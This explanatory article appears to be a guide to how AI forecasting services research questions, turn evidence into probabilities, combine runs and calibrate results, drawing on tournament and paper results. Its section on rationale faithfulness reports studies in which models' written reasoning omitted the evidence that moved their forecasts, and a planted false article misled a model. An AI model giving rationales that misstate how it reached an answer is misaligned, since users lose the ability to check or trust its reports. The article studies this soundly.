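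Bots can also make the opposite error and treat an open question as already resolved. Metaculus questions usually concern what happens after they open, but a bot that reads about an earlier event of the same kind may conclude that the answer is yes. One bot maker lost 90 peer points this way. For comparison, the winner of the spring 2026 tournament averaged about 19 points per question. Metaculus tells its own bots in their prompt that the criteria "have not yet been satisfied".

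The word "already" in a rationale is therefore worth a second look. In the same Kalshi run, FutureSearch's system gave xAI a 78% chance of having a top-ranked AI model in 2026, when the market price was 50%. According to the rationale, xAI had "likely already achieved" this in January, with a probability of about 60% that January's ranking counted under Kalshi's rules. If it counted, the answer was certainly yes. If *x* is the chance that xAI would qualify some other way, then:

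0.78 = 0.60 + 0.40*x*

This gives *x* = 0.45, so if January didn't count, the system's own figures imply a forecast of about 45%, slightly below the market. The disagreement came entirely from one fact about the past, whether January counted, which a user could have checked by reading the contract's rules.

The same rationale relies on "multiple sources" that agree about January. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if they copied one another. Suppose a claim starts with a 20% chance of being true, and a news report of it is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which raises the probability to 94%. Three rewrites of one wire story multiply the odds by only 4, which raises the probability to 50%. An agent that counts articles can therefore become very confident based on a single reporter's work.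 A long list of sources, such as the 212 behind the forecast about colds, doesn't prevent this error unless the important claims trace back to different origins.

Unit errors are cruder but serious. The maker of nostreambot, the highest-placed open-source bot in the spring tournament, lost 80 points on one question because of a units bug. If a question asks for millions of barrels and the rationale discusses thousands, the forecast may be off by a factor of a thousand, however good the research was. Users can guard against this by comparing the answer with the last known value.

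Agents can't read some web pages. De Neufville says that JavaScript, the code many sites use to build a page in the browser, is a particular obstacle. Metaculus, citing the bot's maker, says that GreeneiBot2, which won the spring tournament, takes screenshots of the pages that will settle a question and has a model read the images. If a rationale cites news stories about a statistic but never the official table named in the resolution criteria, the agent may have been unable to read the table. The user can then open the table, add the current figure and its date to the question, and run the forecast again.

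## Turning evidence into a probability

After the research ends, the system must turn its dossier into a probability. In the simplest design, a language model reads the dossier and a page of instructions, writes out its reasoning and finishes with a percentage. Bosse and colleagues cut the model off from the web at this stage, which let them give old dossiers to a model released weeks later. No formula links the evidence to the percentage unless the scaffold adds one, so the instructions affect the forecast.

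### The standard prompt

Metaculus publishes the prompt its own bots use, and has kept it almost unchanged since 2024. The prompt describes the model as a professional forecaster at a job interview and provides the question, the resolution criteria, a news summary and the date. Before answering, the model must write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, since "the world changes slowly most of the time".

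Stating the time left helps the agent avoid forecasting whether something will ever happen when the question is whether it will happen by March. Suppose a company has a 40% chance of going bankrupt within a year, and the risk is the same every month. Its chance of going bankrupt within three months is then 1 − 0.6^(1/4), or about 12%. Bosse and colleagues prompt the model to consider several periods like this, so that its short-term and long-term figures are consistent. They also instruct it to be more sceptical if most of the window has passed without news.

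Stating the status quo guards against slant in the dossier by giving models a starting point that doesn't depend on headlines. News reports mostly cover changes and plans, so a collection of them makes change look more likely than it is. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found that adding news made models' forecasts worse on some topics. Models gave too much weight to rumours and the latest events. The status quo can be either Yes or No. For example, it is Yes if the question is whether a prime minister will still be in office in March.

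The two scenarios guard against one-sidedness. In describing how the less likely outcome could happen, the model may identify a route it had overlooked, such as a court ruling or an early election. Karkar and Chopra describe another failure, definition drift, in which the model ends up answering a slightly different question. None of the steps addresses this directly, and the prompt's only protection against it is the text of the criteria.

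Good evidence supports the advice about the status quo. Metaculus reports that 80% of the yes/no questions in the spring 2025 tournament resolved No. In Bosse and colleagues' set, 71% did. Questions in that set about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months "almost invariably" resolved No. But the advice doesn't fully correct the models. Bosse and colleagues also included it in their prompt, and their models still gave average probabilities of 37% to 42% when only 29% of the events happened.

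### Starting from a base rate

Metaculus's prompt doesn't mention base rates, but other prompts start with them. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of simulated environments for training and testing forecasting agents, the prompt has the agent find out how comparable cases usually turn out before it looks at the specifics. An agent that starts with the specifics can give too much weight to a vivid but unusual story.

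The adjustment from the base rate to the case at hand is easiest to follow in odds. Here is an example with invented numbers. A city says that its new tram line will open by June 30. Of 40 comparable lines, 10 opened by the date announced at this stage, so the base rate is 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. This line already has its safety certificate. Suppose that 80% of the punctual lines had theirs by this point, but only 20% of the late ones. The certificate is four times as common among punctual lines, so it multiplies the odds by 4. They become 4 to 3, a probability of 57%. The drivers' union is also threatening to strike, and such threats are half as common before punctual openings as before late ones. That halves the odds to 2 to 3, and the forecast comes out at 40%. In general:

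final odds = base odds × multiplier₁ × multiplier₂ × …

probability = odds / (1 + odds)

The method can go wrong if the agent counts the same evidence twice or chooses the wrong comparison. Several rewrites of one wire story, for example, should count only once. Similarly, if the line needed test runs to get its certificate, news that the runs are finished adds nothing to news of the certificate, but an agent that multiplied the odds by 4 again would raise the forecast to 73%. The comparison matters because it sets the base rate. If three of this city's own four tram lines opened on time, the base rate is 75%, and the same two adjustments lead to 86%. The agent in the Gulf of America example chose the wrong comparison when it dropped its forecast to 5%, since few attempts to rename a place have a presidential order behind them.

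*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes AuditForecast, a scaffold that makes the agent do this arithmetic openly. The agent first looks for a statistical model that suits the question, such as a standard model of price movements for a question about a share price. It fetches the inputs and computes a base probability with code. It then lists factors that the base probability may not cover, discards any that it does, merges those that share a cause, and gives each remaining factor a multiplier. The program does the final multiplication.

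Cao and colleagues compared AuditForecast with an ordinary search agent on live questions that resolved in April and May 2026. When both used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, AuditForecast improved the Brier score from 0.1342 to 0.1225 on Polymarket questions and from 0.1028 to 0.0870 on Kalshi questions. The largest improvement on Polymarket was for cryptocurrency questions, which suit a statistical model. On Kalshi it was for entertainment questions, for less obvious reasons. On every platform, the base probability did better with adjustments than alone. AuditForecast also changes what the agent looks up, so these results don't isolate the effect of the odds arithmetic.

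Explicit arithmetic can also make forecasts less accurate. Murphy (2026) tested a stricter procedure in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, a revised version of the paper on the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster. For each search result, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the result would be if the event were going to happen, and separately how typical it would be if not. The ratio of the two ratings became a multiplier. On 80 questions, the best version of this procedure had a Brier score of about 0.117. That was worse than the score of about 0.088 when the model used its own judgment to revise its probability on the same evidence, but better than the 0.136 from keeping the starting probability.

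Overlap between search results may explain why Murphy's multipliers did worse and Cao and colleagues' did better. Murphy's procedure produced a multiplier for every search, and many searches find the same evidence. It worked best when Murphy shrank the multipliers to about a third of their strength on the log scale. AuditForecast uses a few factors and merges those that overlap. But the two tests also used different questions and models, so overlap is only a plausible explanation.

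Telling a model to reason this way has done little to improve its forecasts. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 37 additions to a minimal prompt on four models from 2024, without web search. An instruction to start from the base rate improved the Brier score by 0.011, a difference that was indistinguishable from chance in their main analysis. An instruction to use Bayesian reasoning, the formal name for this kind of updating, worsened the score by 0.030. Those models had to recall base rates from memory, while a current agent can look them up, so the result may understate how much base rates help today.

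### Breaking the question into parts

An agent can also estimate a probability by splitting the question into smaller ones. To forecast whether a merger will close by June, it might ask whether the regulator will object, whether shareholders will approve, and how long similar reviews have taken.

Bosse and colleagues tested this on 500 of their questions. For each one, an agent wrote three to five subquestions, worded so that someone who had never seen the main question could answer them. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions. Gemini 3 Pro then forecast the main question twice, once from the original dossier alone and once with the subquestion research and forecasts added:

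| | Brier score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original dossier | 0.141 | 0.122 to 0.161 |
| With subquestions | 0.132 | 0.115 to 0.149 |

To check whether this could be luck, Bosse and colleagues drew 10,000 random resamples of the questions. The subquestion version did better in 94.4% of them. They call the improvement significant, but it falls just short of the usual 95% threshold, even on the more lenient one-sided test.

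The subquestion version also drew on more research, done two days later. Two days of news probably matters little for questions with two months to run, but the extra research could account for much of the gain. Schoenegger and colleagues' results support that explanation, since telling a model to decompose the question, with no research, didn't help. A stricter test would compare the subquestion version with one that spent the same extra effort researching the main question.

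The gain came entirely from calibration. The calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, but the forecasts got slightly worse at separating events that happened from those that didn't (from 0.091 to 0.083, where higher is better). The subquestions seem to have made the model's confidence more appropriate without helping it tell which events would happen. A statistical correction to the final probabilities might do the same for less money.

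It is also doubtful that models choose the right subquestions. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026), a crux is a factual question on which a model's repeated forecasts disagree and whose answer could change the conclusion. The researchers had a model read scouting reports on 59 college basketball games and name the cruxes in advance, then compared nine forecasts of each game, made from the same reports, to find the actual cruxes. For Iowa State against Kentucky, the model expected free throws to matter, but the forecasts disagreed about how many turnovers Iowa State had forced in an earlier game.

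After grouping cruxes that meant the same thing, Reber and colleagues found that 13% of the groups contained both predicted and actual cruxes. Shuffling the labels at random would have given 39%. On 15 Metaculus questions, 40% of the groups contained both, compared with 71% for shuffled labels. The models were small, and on the Metaculus questions the model that named the cruxes hadn't seen the research. But the basketball model had read every report, so more reading doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The measure finds the facts on which forecasts differ, so it misses any important fact that all the forecasts get wrong in the same way.

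### Chains of conditions

When an event requires several steps to succeed in turn, multiplying separate estimates for each step can be misleading, because the steps may not be independent. Suppose a bill must get through a committee, a vote in each of two chambers, a final vote on a compromise text, and a signature. An agent that judges each step 70% likely and treats them as independent gets 0.7⁵, or 17%.

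That is probably too low for a bill. A bill that clears the committee likely has the party leadership's support, which will also help it in later votes. The agent should therefore estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have succeeded. With invented figures of 0.70, 0.85, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.95, the combined probability is 46%.

The second calculation is always valid, because the chance that several things all happen is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. The first calculation is the special case in which success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. It would suit a project that needs five unrelated suppliers to deliver on time, unless something like a port strike could delay them all. One check is to imagine that the first step has succeeded and see whether the estimate for the second changes. It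 usually rises when the steps depend on the same people, money or political support. It can fall if, for example, a company has to spend most of its budget on the first step.

A chain also covers only one route to the outcome. The bill's contents might pass as part of a budget instead. If there is a 10% chance of that when the main route fails, the total probability becomes 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.10, or about 51%. When a rationale lists everything that must go right, as FutureSearch's did for the colds question, users can check whether it omits other routes and whether the steps are independent.

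In Bosse and colleagues' experiment, the final model received the subquestion forecasts as evidence, with a warning not to anchor on them too much. It couldn't simply multiply them. The agents that made them weren't given the main question, so they had no reason to assume that the other subquestions had turned out favorably for it.

### Reading a deadline off a distribution

For questions like "Will X happen before date D?", Mantic has its model estimate when X will happen. Mantic explains the method in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post published by Thinking Machines in March 2026. The model chooses several scenarios that could lead to X, gives each a weight, and sets a probability distribution for the timing under each. A program combines these into one distribution and calculates the probability that X happens before D.

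Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government might sign a trade deal. In the fast scenario, with weight 0.3, talks are nearly complete and the average wait is 60 days. In the slow one, with weight 0.7, they have stalled and the average wait is 600 days. If the chance of signing is the same every day within each scenario, the waiting times are exponential, and the probability of a deal within *t* days is:

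P(*t*) = 0.3 × (1 − e^(−*t*/60)) + 0.7 × (1 − e^(−*t*/600))

| Deadline | Fast scenario | Slow scenario | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 39% | 5% | 15% |
| 90 days | 78% | 14% | 33% |
| 365 days | nearly 100% | 46% | 62% |

Because all three figures come from the same curve, the probability for a year can't be lower than the probability for 90 days, as it might be if a model answered three separate yes/no questions. The curve also shows how the forecast should change as time passes. If 90 days go by without a deal, the weight on the fast scenario drops from 0.3 to 0.1, and the chance of a deal in the next 90 days is 20%, down from 33% for the first 90. Metaculus's prompt leaves the model to make this adjustment intuitively.

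The shape of the curve has to suit the event. A constant daily chance would be wrong for a deal that ministers can sign only at a summit in May. This example also assumes that a deal will come eventually, and it may not. Mantic's training tests added its research and distribution tools at the same time, so they don't show how much the distributions help on their own.

### Whether the rationale explains the number

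The rationale that a service returns with its probability may not describe how the model reached it. Researchers call a rationale faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. An unfaithful rationale can be well argued and factually correct, but a user who checks it is not checking what the forecast was based on.

In September 2024, a user asked FiveThirtyNine, the Center for AI Safety's bot, how likely China was to land on the moon before 2050. The bot retrieved sources and gave a probability of 85%, with a detailed analysis. ChatGPT, without those sources, gave the same probability and a similarly detailed analysis. The two gave similar answers to a few other questions, and the user saw no sign that the sources had any effect.

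The result is suggestive, but the test was informal. China's moon programme is well known, so a model could estimate the probability from its training alone. Exact matches are also less surprising because models tend to give round numbers. One bot maker in Metaculus's 2025 survey asked models for probabilities precise to 1%, but they mostly kept answering in steps of 5% or 10%.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test on a small model trained for forecasting. They removed one news article at a time from the model's dossier and tracked changes in its probability and reasoning. In 460 cases the probability moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the text of the reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs on the same dossier, so a reader comparing the rationales would have had little sign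 that the article mattered.

That 23% is a rough figure. Sarfati and colleagues averaged only three answers per dossier, so some shifts may have been due to chance. They also measured changes in the reasoning by how similar the wording was, which could miss a small but important change in emphasis.

The rationales much more often showed when false evidence had influenced the model. When Sarfati and colleagues planted an article containing false claims, the model adopted the claims and cited the article on 81% of questions, and adopted them without mentioning it on only 2.5%. The model was easy to mislead, but a user who opened the cited sources would usually have found the misleading article.

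In another test, Sarfati and colleagues made a larger model from the same family answer without writing out any reasoning. On 67% of questions, it gave the answer it most often gave after reasoning, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. Much of the reasoning apparently supports an answer that the model already favours. The model had the articles in both conditions, so this test doesn't show how much the research helped, whereas the user who compared FiveThirtyNine with ChatGPT took the sources away. In Sarfati and colleagues' study, the smaller model was right at least 86% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and no more than about a third of the time when they didn't.

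These were small models, and larger ones may behave differently. Training a model to reason at length doesn't guarantee faithful rationales, however. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) describes tests in which models had to forecast past events while ignoring what they already knew about the outcomes. The models trained for reasoning wrote rationales with the fewest signs of that knowledge, but their forecasts differed most from those of models that didn't know the outcomes.

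A single rationale is also incomplete. In Reber and colleagues' basketball study, the cruxes in one forecast's reasoning covered only 29% of those found by comparing all nine forecasts. A decisive consideration can also appear late, as it did in Murphy's Gulf of America run. The agent's estimate didn't change when it searched for how WorldAtlas makes its maps. The estimate fell only when the agent wrote its final answer, with no new search in between. The average of all five runs was 57%.

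Anyone can check AuditForecast's last step by multiplying its base odds by its listed factors to get the same forecast. But the model chooses those factors, and it could choose them to fit a forecast it would have given anyway. A more direct check is to change one of the facts supplied with the question, such as a company's monthly cancellation rate, and run the forecast again. If the fact is decisive in the rationale but the probability barely changes, the rationale probably overstates its importance. Answers vary between runs, so the user should run each version several times. At $2 to $5 a run, this makes sense only for an important decision.

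## Combining and correcting forecasts

A system can give different answers when it runs twice on the same question in one afternoon. One run finds a key document that another misses, or uses a poor base rate from early on. In Murphy's five runs on the Gulf of America question, the forecasts averaged 57% and had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Many systems therefore make several forecasts and combine them into one, called an ensemble. Some then apply a statistical correction.

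### Why averaging helps

Suppose a system makes *K* forecasts of one question, *p*₁ to *p*_K, with average *p̄*, and the outcome is *o*. Then:

average of (*p*_k − *o*)² = (*p̄* − *o*)² + average of (*p*_k − *p̄*)²

The left side is the average Brier score of the single runs. The right side is the score of the averaged forecast plus the spread of the runs around it. The averaged forecast therefore never scores worse than the single runs do on average, and its advantage grows as the runs disagree more. The Gulf of America question resolved No, so the averaged forecast scored 0.32, while single runs scored about 0.36 on average. Averaging reduces the effect of a bad run, but it also reduces the effect of an unusually good one. The run that discovered the fixed map images had said 28%, which scored 0.08.

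Averaging *K* runs reduces only the error that the runs don't share. That error shrinks to 1/*K* of its size, so three runs remove two thirds of it, five remove 80% and ten remove 90%. In Murphy's tests, three runs gave about five sixths of the improvement that five gave, which matches the ratio of two thirds to 80%.

Alur and colleagues improved the AIA Forecaster's Brier score on ForecastBench from 0.1182 to 0.1140 by averaging ten runs. By extrapolation, averaging an unlimited number of runs would only improve it to about 0.1135. The remaining error comes from mistakes common to all the runs and from the unpredictability of the events.

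### Mean, median or supervisor

Suppose that five runs return 2%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The usual ways of merging them give quite different answers:

| Method | Merged forecast |
|---|---|
| Mean | 16% |
| Log-odds average | 9% |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | 7% |
| Median | 5% |

A log-odds average converts each probability to the logarithm of its odds, takes the mean and converts the result back. When most runs give probabilities near the same extreme, either 0% or 100%, the result stays closer to that extreme than a plain mean does.

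The best answer depends on why one run gave 60%. The median rightly ignores that run if it misread the question, but discards the most important evidence if it was the only run to find a new court ruling. FutureSearch's Kalshi pipeline uses the median of three forecasts, one from Gemini and two from Claude Opus, so that two forecasts that agree can overrule an outlier. On the xAI question, the three forecasts were 62%, 78% and 82%, so the pipeline reported 78%.

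The choice of how to combine forecasts has made little difference in tests. Alur and colleagues measured Brier scores of 0.1138 for the median, 0.1140 for the mean and 0.1142 for the mean without the extremes. Murphy found that the log-odds average did slightly better than the mean, though the difference could be due to chance, and that the median did slightly worse than both.

The AIA Forecaster's supervising agent instead investigates the points on which the ten runs disagree. It then proposes a new probability and rates its confidence that the change is an improvement. The system uses the new probability only if that confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the mean. Alur and colleagues compared this with simpler arrangements:

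| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 or 0.1199 |
| A model picks the best of ten runs | 0.1191 |
| A model reads all ten and makes a new forecast without searching | 0.1168 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor that searches | 0.1125 |

Models that read the forecasts without doing more research did worse than simple averaging. After inspecting the reasoning, Alur and colleagues suggest that these models gave too much weight to outliers. The searching supervisor beat the mean, but only by 0.0015. Alur and colleagues report two scores for a single run that differ by slightly more than this, presumably because they drew different runs each time. Murphy briefly tried a similar supervisor, and it did worse than the mean. A supervisor is therefore a weak reason to choose one service over another.

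### Why similar models add little

Runs of one model share its blind spots, so it makes sense to try combining different models. How much this helps depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. If *n* equally accurate forecasters have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, their average is worth as much as this many independent forecasters:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

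The formula comes from survey sampling, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. At that correlation, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and a hundred would be equivalent to only 1.3. The paper also cites earlier research that puts the correlation for people between 0.1 and 0.3. At 0.2, three people are equivalent to 2.1 independent forecasters.

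Something similar happened with COVID-19 case forecasts from statistical models of disease. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) calculates that combining the forecasts would have brought a 97% improvement if the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated. The actual improvement was 34%. The models fell into a few families, and errors within a family often had correlations above 0.95.

The 0.77 correlation probably exaggerates how much the language models' judgment overlaps. When an event with a true chance of 10% happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, and the correlation includes this shared error. The human figure also comes from separate research, so the two figures may not be comparable.

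Even with a correlation of 0.77, averaging three equally accurate models would cut the Brier score by about 15%. By the same formula, the AIA Forecaster's ten runs had a correlation of about 0.96, and averaging them cut the score by less than 4%. Adding other models would therefore help more than adding runs of the same one, provided the models were equally accurate.

Finding such models is difficult. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), the more accurate models are, the more their errors coincide, and models from the same developer also tend to err together. A developer who wants more variety may have to accept a weaker model. Suppose a weaker model joins a better one with equal weight, and its typical error is *r* times as large. Their average beats the better model only if:

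*r*² + 2*ρr* < 3

An equal-weight average of two models' forecasts can be more accurate than the better model alone, provided the weaker model's typical error isn't too much larger. The limit is about 54% larger when the correlation between their errors is 0.2, but only about 5% when it is 0.9.

Murphy tried adding two weaker models, Kimi K2 and Gemini Flash, to Gemini Pro. On ForecastBench, each addition made the forecasts worse. All three models had the same prompts, tools and search engine, so their forecasts were very similar. On 113 Metaculus questions, where the models differed more, adding Kimi raised the score from 34.6 to 37.1 (100 is perfect), but adding Flash as well lowered it to 35.0. Mantic's best ensemble also mixes models from different developers.

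### Stretching forecasts that are too cautious

A merged forecast can still be too close to 50%. Developers often correct this with Platt scaling:

*p*′ = σ(*a* · logit(*p*) + *b*)

Here logit(*p*) is the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and σ converts log-odds back into a probability. The formula raises the odds to the power *a* and multiplies the result by e^*b*. For example, a forecast of 80% has odds of 4 to 1. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, the corrected odds are 4^1.5 = 8 to 1, or 89%. Values of *a* above 1 push forecasts away from 50%, and values below 1 pull them toward it. Changing *b* moves all forecasts up or down. Developers usually choose the values of *a* and *b* that would have worked best on resolved questions.

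Alur and colleagues say that language models hedge, probably because they are trained on people's ratings of their answers. One test question was whether César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. The record had stood for 14 years, and the model calculated a chance above 99% that it would survive any given week. After allowing for swimmers preparing in Paris, the model estimated 98%, then lowered that to 97% to "hedge" against unknowns. The last change barely affected the Brier score, but hedging matters more in the middle of the scale. They say that an event with a true probability of 85% often gets a forecast of 60%.

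Averages can also be too cautious even when no individual forecaster is. Suppose an event's probability starts at 50%, and two agents each find a different, independent piece of evidence that justifies raising it to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone with both pieces would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, and get 84%. If both agents had found the same evidence, 70% would be right. This effect of averaging probably explains some of what Alur and colleagues attribute to hedging, because human superforecasters' combined forecasts also improved with stretching, most at *a* = 1.72.

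The AIA Forecaster uses *a* = √3 (about 1.73) and *b* = 0, which turns 80% into 92%. Alur and colleagues took this value of *a* from earlier theoretical work to avoid tailoring it to their test questions. Stretching the mean of ten runs this way improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than the averaging had produced. Most of the improvement came from forecasts of 20% to 40% and 60% to 80%. Alur and colleagues report the same score for the complete system, so it isn't clear that the supervisor still helps once the forecasts have been stretched.

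Metaculus found a larger benefit when it analyzed bots from two tournament seasons. Platt scaling improved the bots' Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes/no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. Both gains were statistically significant.

Stretching forecasts away from 50% makes them less accurate if they are already well calibrated. Moving forecasts from 80% to 92% raises their expected Brier score by about 0.014 if the events happen 80% of the time, and lowers it by the same amount if they happen 92% of the time. On a single question, stretching worsens the score whenever the original forecast was on the wrong side of 50%.

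A single correction may also not suit every kind of question. Murphy's system tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on temperature data, so Murphy fitted a separate *b* for each source. A system that is already well calibrated has little to gain from correction, and neither a single *b* nor separate values made a significant overall difference to the full system. Separate values did help a model working without search.

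Some errors are better corrected by shifting forecasts than by stretching them. Bosse and colleagues' models, for example, overestimated how often events would happen. Stretching would correctly lower a forecast of 40% but would raise one of 60%, whereas a negative *b* lowers both. However, a negative *b* would make forecasts worse if a developer fitted it to questions about change, which mostly resolve No, and then applied it to a question such as whether a minister will *stay* in office.

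Users should be wary of stretching a service's forecasts themselves, because they need many resolved questions to choose *a* and *b*, and the service may have already applied a correction. If the AIA Forecaster turned 80% into 92% and a user repeated the same correction, the result would be 98%.

### Limits on extreme answers

Some developers also stop their systems from giving probabilities very close to 0% or 100%. FutureSearch keeps its yes/no forecasts between 3% and 97% because, it says, even near-certain outcomes retain some uncertainty.

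Suppose a limit raises a system's forecast from 0.1% to 3%. If the event happens, the limit improves the Brier score from 0.998 to 0.941. If it doesn't, the limit worsens the score by 0.0009. The limit therefore improves the average score if events given 0.1% happen more than about 1.55% of the time. They could easily happen that often if the system sometimes misreads a question or relies on an outdated figure.

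The limit helps even more in a Metaculus tournament, because the peer score is logarithmic. If the event happens, a bot that forecast 3% scores about 340 points more than it would have with a forecast of 0.1%. If the event doesn't happen, it scores about 3 points less, so one gain of 340 points makes up for more than a hundred of these losses.

But someone assessing a rare risk has different needs from someone running a tournament bot. Suppose a company would lose $50 million if a supplier collapsed. At a 1% risk, the expected loss is $500,000, and at 0.01% it is $5,000. FutureSearch would report 3% in both cases, which implies an expected loss of $1.5 million, so its 3% is best read as "3% or less".

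The limit doesn't apply to every kind of forecast. One of FutureSearch's example decision forecasts gives a 0% chance that a house seller accepts if the buyers walk away without making an offer. A seller can't accept an offer that was never made, so this example doesn't show that the system can estimate small risks.

To estimate a risk below 3%, a user can ask about each condition in a chain that would lead to it. If the service gives a 10% chance that the supplier loses its main customer, and a 5% chance that its bank then refuses a loan, the risk of a collapse by that route is 0.5%. For risks with a long record, such as house fires, historical frequencies are a better source.

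### Making related forecasts agree

A system that treats every question separately can contradict itself. Suppose it gives a 40% chance that two countries will sign a trade deal by June and a 30% chance that they will sign it by December. That is impossible, because any deal signed by June is also signed by December. Changing both forecasts to 35% improves their combined Brier score whatever happens:

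| Outcome | Sum of the two scores before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No deal by December | 0.250 | 0.245 |
| Deal by June | 0.850 | 0.845 |
| Deal between June and December | 0.650 | 0.545 |

FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast* traces linked forecasts of this kind to 1966, when Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation drew up grids showing how each future event would change the chances of the others. Experts filled in the grids by hand, so updating them was slow. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) uses contradictions between related forecasts to test language models.

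FutureSearch now reconciles forecasts automatically. Its *World Modeling* explains that the system looks for shared drivers, the underlying developments that several questions depend on. For example, forecasts of OpenAI's revenue and its stock market listing might both depend on how fast its sales grow. After the agents research a new question, the system compares their answer with related forecasts and adjusts it if they imply different views of the drivers. It uses the user's own past forecasts and those that FutureSearch and other users have published. The user sees which forecasts the system considered and whether it changed the answer.

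FutureSearch tested reconciliation on BTF-3, its own set of resolved questions, with nine forecasting agents. All nine agents' Brier scores improved, by 0.0003 to 0.0031, and four of the gains were statistically significant. For comparison, FutureSearch's best system scores 0.116 on the benchmark. Most BTF-3 questions have no related questions, so reconciliation doesn't change their forecasts. On the questions it does adjust, the average gain is about 0.0048. Reconciliation costs a few dollars for the whole benchmark, compared with a few thousand for the research.

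All nine agents improved, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they answered the same questions, so a few lucky adjustments could have helped every agent. The trade deal example also doesn't fully justify the method. Correcting a logical contradiction can be guaranteed to help, but deciding that two forecasts imply different rates of sales growth is a judgment, and the system may adjust the wrong forecast.

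Drawing on earlier forecasts also makes new ones less independent. If an early forecast overestimates OpenAI's growth, the error can spread to forecasts of its listing date and market value. The three forecasts will then agree, and a user may take this as confirmation. Someone who relies on these forecasts for several investments could lose money on all the investments at once.

Repeated runs have the same problem. If a second run is pulled halfway toward the first, the gap between them halves and the system looks more reliable, but their average is only as precise as the average of about 1.6 independent runs. FutureSearch therefore advises users to switch reconciliation off when they run a question several times or compare two wordings. They should also switch it off when they change one fact to see whether the forecast changes, since a pull toward the earlier answer could hide the effect.

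## Choosing and training the model

The research, averaging and corrections described so far can run on any capable language model, so a service has to choose one. It can also train a model specifically to forecast. Both decisions matter more if the model, rather than the scaffold, accounts for a larger share of the service's accuracy.

### Many models with one prompt

The simplest way to compare models is to put them all in the same scaffold. For its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus entered 65 bots of its own, which used one prompt with different models and, in some cases, different search tools. Each bot searched for news, ran the prompt five times and submitted a combined forecast. Some of their scores against one another were:

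| Model | Average peer score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 11.3 | 7.2 to 15.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, high reasoning | 8.9 | 6.4 to 11.5 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 8.6 | 5.1 to 12.1 |
| o3 | 8.5 | 5.2 to 11.7 |
| GPT-5.2, standard | 6.5 | 3.7 to 9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | 6.2 | 2.9 to 9.5 |
| GPT-5.1, standard | 4.6 | 1.3 to 7.8 |

On yes/no questions, a 7-point lead means that a bot typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 7% higher than its rival's, such as 64% instead of 60%.

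The models' intervals overlap too much to show which is best. The clearest pattern is that models did better on a high reasoning setting, which lets them write out more working before they answer. Metaculus ran eight models on both the high setting and a lower one, and all eight scored better on the high setting. If the setting made no difference and the eight comparisons were independent, the chance of that result would be 1 in 256, but they aren't fully independent because all the models answered the same questions. The gain was almost 7 points for GPT-5.1 but only 2 to 3 points for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

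Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-5.2 scored lower than GPT-5.1 on the high setting, and o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, came fourth. All of these models now have successors, so the ranking is a poor guide to which model a service should use today.

### What the scaffold adds

A Metaculus bot with a single prompt and OpenAI's o1 model won the first tournament of 2025, and one with o3 came second of 96 in the next. These results suggested that scaffolds mattered little. But most competitors in the first tournament had chosen cheaper models than o1, according to Metaculus, so many of the elaborate scaffolds were running on weaker models.

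By fall 2025, 34 of 39 surveyed bot makers were using a frontier model (one of the most capable available), and good scaffolds began to stand out. The best single-prompt bot placed 14th of 134 that season and 18th of 173 the next. Both ranks are about a tenth of the way down the field, so the second doesn't show a further decline.

Metaculus estimates the effect of scaffolding by comparing the five best scaffolded bots of fall 2025 with single-prompt bots. The scaffolded bots scored 5 to 11 points more per question, which is equivalent to giving the actual outcome a probability of 63% to 67% instead of 60%. Metaculus also estimates that frontier models with a single prompt improve by about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, the scaffolded bots' advantage equals about six to twelve months of model progress, with a midpoint of about nine.

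This estimate probably overstates the benefit of scaffolds. Metaculus chose the five bots because they had finished at the top, so some of their lead was luck. In the spring tournament, the 95% interval for a typical top-ten bot was about 8.5 points wide, so luck could have affected scores substantially. Most bots finished below the best single-prompt bot, though some of them used weaker models. An average scaffold could therefore add nothing, even if a good one is worth nine months.

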